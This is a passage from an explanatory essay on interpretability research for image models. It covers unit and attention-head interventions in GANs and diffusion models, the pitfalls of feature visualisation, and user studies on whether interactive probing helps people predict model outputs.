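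Their tests of a smaller network don't settle the question either. When the encoder, the network's first part, passed on 8,192 numbers instead of 32,768, the outputs for an animal varied in species and viewing angle. The smaller network kept the pose early in training but lost it as the pictures became more realistic. So the features that survive depend on the network's capacity as well as on the two collections. A network that loses an animal's pose at this stage might still have variables for eyes and ears.

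As Barez and colleagues note, different internal processes can produce the same outputs, so outputs alone cannot show which process a network uses. Suppose network A doubles a number and then adds 2, while network B adds 1 and then doubles the result. Both return 2x + 2 for every x, so no input can distinguish them. A researcher could distinguish them by adding 3 to the number that passes from the first step to the second, which raises A's output by 3 and B's by 6. The problem is worse with real networks because users can try only some of the possible inputs.

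### Switching units on and off

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, made this kind of change inside networks that generate scenes from random numbers. They first looked for units that were active where a particular object appeared. In a generator of dining rooms, for instance, one unit was active over tables of different colours and shapes. Such a match doesn't show that the unit causes the table, so they also forced sets of units off or on, and used a separate segmentation network to measure the change in the picture:

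$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

Here s_c marks the pixels that show object c (such as a tree), x_on is the picture with the units forced on, and x_off is the picture with them forced off. A large δ means the units affect how much of the object appears.

Bau and colleagues switched off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a network that generates images of conference rooms, and most of the people disappeared. Switching off different sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. In a network that generates images of churches, they switched on 20 "door" units at chosen places. Doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited each building, but not in the sky or on trees.

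They also found 20 units linked to visible artefacts. Switching these off lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units instead gave a distance of 43.17, so the improvement probably depended on which units were switched off.

These experiments are evidence that the generators represent objects and don't only reproduce patterns of pixels, because the same units affected doors of many kinds and the result depended on the surroundings. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues write that the network "understands when it can and cannot compose objects", but the experiment shows only that the same change to the door units has different effects on a wall and in the sky. They list as open questions why a door can't appear in the sky and how later layers suppress it. Forcing door units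 on in the sky may also create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, so the lack of a door may be weak evidence of how the generator normally places doors.

Switching off 20 chair units in a generator of conference rooms made the chairs smaller and sparser but rarely removed them. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs, but the chairs may instead depend on more than 20 units. For comparison, 65 units in one layer of a living-room generator matched sofas. Switching off more chair units would help to decide between these explanations.

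Many units have no obvious meaning to people. Bau and colleagues asked people to label all 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator, and at least half of the labels agreed for only 201 units. The other 311 may represent things people have no word for, or may matter only in combination with other units.

These generators received no input picture, so none of this directly refutes Chen and colleagues, but the same intervention could test their claim. Their translation network is based on StyleGAN2, which also generates a picture layer by layer, so researchers could look for units that match dogs' ears and switch them off. If the ears disappeared from the resulting cats and the rest stayed the same, the network would have a separable representation of ears. Whether that counts as understanding would still depend on how the word is defined.

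### Attention heads and a unicorn's horn

Researchers have made similar interventions in diffusion models that generate pictures from text. These models contain cross-attention heads, small components through which words affect different places in the picture. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how to turn the attention to one word into a heat map over the picture. For the word "horn", the map might be bright above a horse's forehead. This match alone wouldn't show that the head causes the horn, just as finding a unit that matched a table in GAN Dissection didn't show that the unit caused the table.

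In *Patch Explorer*, Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues (2025) built a tool that lets users change the output of individual heads. They traced a unicorn's horn to two heads in the same layer. Multiplying those heads' output by zero removed the horn, and increasing their output made it more pronounced. The same heads affected the horns of other animals. Replacing the heads' output at selected places with their output for the word "unicorn" added a horn to a horse. Turning down another head removed Pegasus's wings.

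This intervention gives stronger evidence than changing the prompt from "horse" to "unicorn", which could affect every head at once. It shows that changing the output of a few heads is enough to add a horn, but not that these heads store what a horn looks like. The word "unicorn" supplies part of the information, and later layers still have to draw a horn that fits the animal. Grabe and colleagues present chosen examples, so it is also unclear how often the heads have the same effect.

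Other work suggests that this isn't unique to one model. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) reports that disturbing single attention heads in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 sometimes changes the lighting, structure or colour of a picture. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) looked for features with a single meaning in combinations of activations instead of in single units. They supported their interpretations with probing classifiers, but a classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects to generate images.

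Activation patching could test this for the sketched cat. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) explains that in this method, researchers run a model on two different prompts and swap activations between the runs. For a cat generator, they could instead use two sketches, one with a single eye and one with two, and copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first. If a second eye appeared, those activations would be enough to produce it under these conditions. The experiment still wouldn't show how the earlier layers recognised the dot as an eye, or whether other parts of the network could also produce the second eye.

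### Pictures about a network

Some methods explain a network by producing another picture, which needs interpretation too. Feature visualisation, for example, turns random noise into a picture that makes one unit in a classifier more active. It does this by gradient ascent, which some searches for fooling images also use. Without further constraints, the result is usually a very fine pattern that means nothing to people, even though the unit responds to it strongly.

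To get a recognisable picture, researchers blur or shift the image between steps, or restrict the software to pictures that a separate generator can produce. Each constraint makes the result easier to read but moves it away from the patterns to which the unit responds most strongly. The result is therefore better understood as an illustration of machine vision than as a record of what the classifier detects. If the generator was trained on realistic photographs, for example, some of the picture's realism comes from the generator.

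Viewers can also see things in an image that aren't there. A visualisation of one classifier's "sunglasses" output seemed to show deserts reflected in the lenses. This was a misreading, although the training photographs did include many reflected landscapes. The enhanced CycleGAN map calls for similar caution. Raising the contrast reveals texture in an area that looked blank, but nobody can recognise a roof with black dots in that texture.

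This is a good reason not to take visualisations at face value, but they can still be useful. An explanation of a network has to account for the network's behaviour, so people can test an interpretation of a visualisation against new outputs. For example, a visualisation of the same classifier's "fence" output included people behind the fence, as did some of the training photographs. If the classifier has learned to associate people with fences, removing the person from such a photograph should lower its "fence" score. Removing an equally large piece of background would be a useful control. If both changes lowered the score equally, the people in the visualisation would be a poor guide to how the classifier recognises fences.

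## Whether interactive probing helps people understand a model

Someone who has changed a hundred drawings and watched how a network's output changes will probably feel familiar with the network. One can test whether they also understand it better by asking them to predict its output for a new drawing. Researchers have mostly run such tests on classifiers and other models that don't turn one picture into another, so the results apply to image-to-image networks only by analogy.

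### Heat maps and edited faces

*Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) argues that people need to change a vision model's input themselves to understand its decisions. One of its examples is a classifier that scores faces from −1 (not smiling) to 1 (smiling). A common way to explain such a score is a heat map, which highlights the pixels that contributed most to it. Four heat-map methods highlighted mainly the mouth and partly the eyes, where people would also look for a smile.

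Their own tool lets the user edit the face. It uses the generator StyleGAN2, in which a list of numbers called a style controls each layer. The software finds the style that best reproduces a photograph. The user then mixes in another face's style at some layers, for example to darken the skin, and the classifier scores the result.

The classifier was unsure whether the person in one photograph was smiling. Darker skin and hair made it confident that the person wasn't, while moderate make-up made it confident that the person was, although the expression hardly changed. On another face, darker skin made no difference, and on a third, make-up lowered the smile score. Closing an open mouth barely lowered the score of two faces, contrary to what the heat maps suggested. Kirchler and colleagues suggest that the make-up effect may come from the training photographs of celebrities, in which women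 at public events often smile and wear make-up.

These are a few case studies without a controlled user study, so they don't show that people who use the tool understand the classifier better. The edits also changed more than one feature. The face with darker skin had darker hair and slightly larger eyes, and any of these could have affected the score. Enlarging the eyes by the same amount without changing the colours would have been a useful control.

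The procedure also works for image-to-image networks, and changing only one thing is easier in a drawing than in a generated face. But a classifier's score shows immediately whether an edit mattered, while a user comparing pictures has to choose which of many differences to look at. This makes it easier for them to find what they expected. Choosing an extractor before running the network limits their freedom to pick differences afterward.

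### Confirmation bias and the 2-4-6 task

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting it. Kirchler and colleagues criticise heat maps for encouraging this bias, but accept that it may persist when people can edit the input.

The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated the problem in 1960. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he said whether each one fitted. Many guessed a rule such as "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets like 8-10-12, which always fitted. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six people named it without first naming a wrong one.

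A user who draws only well-formed cats is in the same position:

| | Wason's task | A sketch-to-cat network |
|---|---|---|
| The user's guess | The numbers go up by two | The network adds fur to cats |
| A possible actual rule | Any increasing numbers | The network adds fur to any closed outline |
| Test that fits both | 8-10-12 | A well-formed cat |
| Test that separates them | 1-2-3 | A teapot |

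Drawing more well-formed cats won't show the user what the network does with other shapes, so the procedure for testing a guess includes a case that could refute it.

Drawing more cats can also help, though. Suppose the network adds fur only when the head fills at least half the canvas. Then the guess that it adds fur to cats is too broad. Drawing a small cat would reveal the error, but drawing a teapot wouldn't, since it would come back without fur as expected. A user who doesn't know whether a guess is too broad or too narrow should draw both unusual cats and things that aren't cats.

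Image outputs are also harder to judge than the answers in Wason's task, where participants got a clear yes or no. Given a picture of a teapot, a network may return a brown texture that one person calls fur and another calls noise, and someone who expects fur is more likely to see it. The user could avoid this bias by asking someone who doesn't know their guess to label the outputs.

### What users say about interactive tools

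Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, asked 24 people to use explanations of a bird classifier. Some participants knew a lot about machine learning or birds, and others knew little. The explanations were heat maps, bar charts that scored concepts such as "wings", and prototypes, which are regions of training photographs that are important to the model's classifications.

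Each kind of explanation came in a static version and three interactive ones, which let participants either filter out less important information, point at the explanation to see how image regions and bird parts matched, or edit the bird. For editing, six menus each offered two versions of a body part, such as a red or a blue wing, and an edit could change the explanation and the prediction. Every participant tried all 12 combinations, with about two minutes for each, and named the most and least important parts of the bird according to the explanation.

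Twelve participants said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming, and 18 liked the labels. Twenty found editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning at a high level, and six used it to correct their reading of a confusing static explanation. But 12 found editing overwhelming, and 11 struggled to separate the effects of different edits. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model didn't differ significantly between the versions. The explanations were mock-ups made by the researchers, so the study can't show whether people learned something true about a working classifier.

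In 61 of the 72 trials with editing, participants changed one body part at a time and restored it before trying another. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that tools prevent simultaneous edits because they make cause and effect harder to follow. This is good advice for a first pass, but it can miss the effects of combinations. Six menus with two options each allow 2⁶ = 64 birds, and single edits reach only seven of them, including the original. Suppose a classifier's output changed only when both the wing and the beak were red. If the original bird had neither, no single edit would change the output, and the user might conclude that neither part matters. Trying all 15 pairs of edits would reveal the effect.

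*Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) evaluated an interactive website that explains how Stable Diffusion makes pictures from text. Users choose from 13 prompts and can compare each with a slightly different version. For example, removing a mention of Pixar from the description of a bunny makes the picture less cartoon-like but keeps the pose. Fifty-six people with little knowledge of AI used both the website and a popular blog post, in varying order, and forty-four preferred the website. On a five-point scale for helping them understand how changing a prompt affects the picture, participants rated the website 4.16 and the blog post 2.86.

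These figures measure preference and how much people thought they had learned. The study included a quiz, but it was meant to check that participants had used each tool, and one question asked which settings the website offered. Lee and colleagues also excluded anyone who got fewer than two of the three questions right for either tool. To measure understanding, they could have shown participants a new pair of prompts and the picture for one of them, then asked them to choose the other picture from several candidates.

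### Studies that measured predictions

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two tests of how well people can predict a model's behavior. In forward simulation, people study examples of a model's inputs and outputs, then predict its output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. People make predictions before and after seeing explanations, so the difference in accuracy should show how much the explanations helped. Some of the gain could come from thinking about the same inputs a second time. Comparing these results with those of a group that predicts twice without explanations would reveal this. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the counterfactual test to language models, with both people and other language models making the predictions.

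In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let people experiment much more freely. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each of 30 reviews, a participant first guessed the classifier's answer, then edited the text to make the classifier less confident and saw how it responded. Participants averaged 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the output for about 225 inputs.

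Some groups also saw explanations during 20 practice reviews, but not during the ten test reviews. The table gives the results for a classifier based on the language model BERT. The middle column covers all 30 reviews, and the last column covers only the test reviews.

| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Test reviews whose label participants reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
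| Highlighted words (LIME) | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Highlighted words (integrated gradients) | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlighted words from a simpler imitation model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same, plus lists of typical words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

Participants guessed the classifier's answers only slightly better than chance, and no explanation significantly improved their guesses. But those who had seen lists of the 20 words most typical of each label could change the classifier's answer far more often. Changing an answer may require knowing only a few words that the classifier associates with a label, while predicting an answer requires weighing all the words in a review. Similarly, someone might learn how to get a good cat from a drawing demo without being able to predict its output for a teapot.

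Every group could edit the reviews, so the study doesn't show whether editing itself helped. The share of correct guesses also includes guesses about the first reviews, made before participants had learned anything, which could hide some improvement. The task may also be unusually hard, since people themselves are only about 60% accurate at recognising fake reviews.

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) found a clearer benefit in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*. They studied a model that answers questions about photographs. One group saw how the model's answer changed, or didn't, when software removed two parts of a photograph. Participants then predicted whether removing a third part would change the answer. They were right 67.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a group that saw no edited photographs. These figures give equal weight to the two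 possible outcomes, so always making the same prediction would score 50%.

In a second test, people predicted whether the model would answer the same question correctly for a different photograph. Those who saw no extra examples scored 58.0%. Scores rose to 62.3% with two random examples, 63.8% with two photographs edited using data on where people look, and 60.0% with two edited using the model's own attention. The best edits beat random examples by 1.5 points, which could be chance, because the standard error of that difference would be about 0.9 points even if every answer were independent. Participants also didn't choose any of the edits, so the study supports showing people controlled comparisons but doesn't test whether they can find good ones themselves.

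In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), eighteen machine-learning experts, mostly students, judged whether a bird classifier's label was right. In one condition they saw a fixed explanation. In the other, they could also select which parts of the photograph the classifier should use and watch its answer change. Over 1,400 decisions, their average accuracy was 72.7% with the fixed explanation and 73.6% with the interactive one, which isn't a significant difference. The test measured whether people could recognise the classifier's errors, which is related to predicting its output but isn't the same.

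The effect may have been small because people took a stable answer as a sign that it was correct. Participants rejected an initial wrong label only 53% of the time when the classifier kept it after their changes, compared with 65% when their changes led it to the right label. Someone probing an image editor could make the same mistake if it painted a mask for an object in the same place after every small change to a photograph that didn't contain that object.

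Interactive tools can also strengthen existing beliefs. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether defendants would reoffend. Participants who could change a defendant's details and watch the prediction change were more likely to find the model's help useful, but their decisions didn't improve. They were also more likely to name age and race as important, and less likely to identify the details that mattered most to the model's predictions.

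*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews earlier studies of explanations that show how a changed input would change the output and also finds mixed results. In one study, the explanations helped people predict an app's decisions. In another, they didn't improve people's predictions about insulin treatment, and people followed the system's advice even when it was wrong.

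### The artists' case for long use

Most of these studies gave people minutes or hours with a model, while an artist may use one for months. In *Explainability-in-Action*, Abuzuraiq and Pasquier (2025) argue that such long, hands-on use can produce tacit understanding, like craftspeople's familiarity with their materials. They relate it to what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-in-action, which means learning from how a situation responds while still working on it. In their view, an explanation is valuable to artists if it helps them get the results they want, even if it doesn't fully describe the model's inner workings. They worry that a constant supply of new models discourages people from getting to know any one well.

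Abuzuraiq and Pasquier built an extension for ComfyUI, a program that displays a diffusion model as connected boxes. An artist can select a layer and rotate its output, add noise to it or multiply it by a number, then see how the picture changes. Like Patch Explorer, the extension changes the model's internals, so the artist learns about the layers as well as the prompt. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier show examples but report no user study, so their claim that artists develop an intuition for each component is untested.

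A test of understanding shouldn't rely on interviews, because people may be unable to put tacit understanding into words. One alternative is to ask artists to produce a given picture. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people sliders that controlled a generator of simple shapes and asked them to match a target. People completed 75% of the tasks when each slider controlled one property, such as size or position, and 15% when each slider changed several properties in unclear ways.

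People can sometimes match a picture without understanding the controls. One participant in Ross and colleagues' study adjusted the confusing sliders while watching a number that showed how close the match was. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) tested 138 people on matching faces and left out such a number for this reason. Small previews beside each slider reduced the number of adjustments but didn't make people significantly faster or more accurate.

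Prediction tests can also give misleading results. Ross and colleagues also asked people to guess a slider's setting from example pictures. For one data set, people did better with the confusing sliders (81%) than with the clear ones (65%), partly because the examples were so alike that people could match pictures by eye. A test for artists should therefore offer several outputs that the same network made from slightly different drawings, so that matching the outline isn't enough.

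The test also has to separate knowledge of one model from general skill. Suppose one group of artists has used model A for six months and another has used model B, and both groups predict outputs from both models. If S with subscripts u and m is the average score of people who used model u when tested on model m, the benefit of familiarity is

$$\frac{(S_{AA}-S_{AB})+(S_{BB}-S_{BA})}{2}$$

If A's users score 70% on A and 55% on B, while B's users score 65% on B and 50% on A, the benefit is (15 + 15)/2 = 15 points. If one group is more skilled overall, or one model is easier to predict, that difference cancels out. Assigning the models at random would also prevent artists from choosing the one they already found easier to predict.

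### Practices for users

The most useful habit is to write down a specific prediction before seeing each output, such as "an eye will appear at the new dot and the fur won't change". None of these studies tested whether predicting first helps people learn. But Arora and colleagues' participants guessed barely better than chance, even though each saw hundreds of outputs, and participants in Liu, Lai and Tan's study found a tool more useful but didn't make better decisions. A user who doesn't record predictions could therefore easily mistake familiarity with a model for understanding it.

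The score has to be compared with a baseline. If a dot becomes an eye half the time, someone guessing at random has only about a 2% chance of being right at least 15 times out of 20. But if 70% of dots become eyes, a person who always predicts an eye will be right about 14 times without knowing where eyes appear, so 15 correct predictions would be weak evidence of understanding.

Confirmation bias is easier to avoid if the user lists the test drawings in advance, including those that could refute the guess. Another person could choose some of them, since Alipour and colleagues' participants learned from comparisons they hadn't selected. The user should first change one thing at a time, then try a few pairs of changes, and keep every result.

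It also helps to look for rules that hold across many drawings. In Arora and colleagues' study, lists of typical words helped people change the classifier's answers more than highlights in individual reviews did. After 50 drawings, a user could write a short list of rules and give it to someone who has never used the network. If that person predicts new outputs better than a similar person without the list, the rules contain information about the network.
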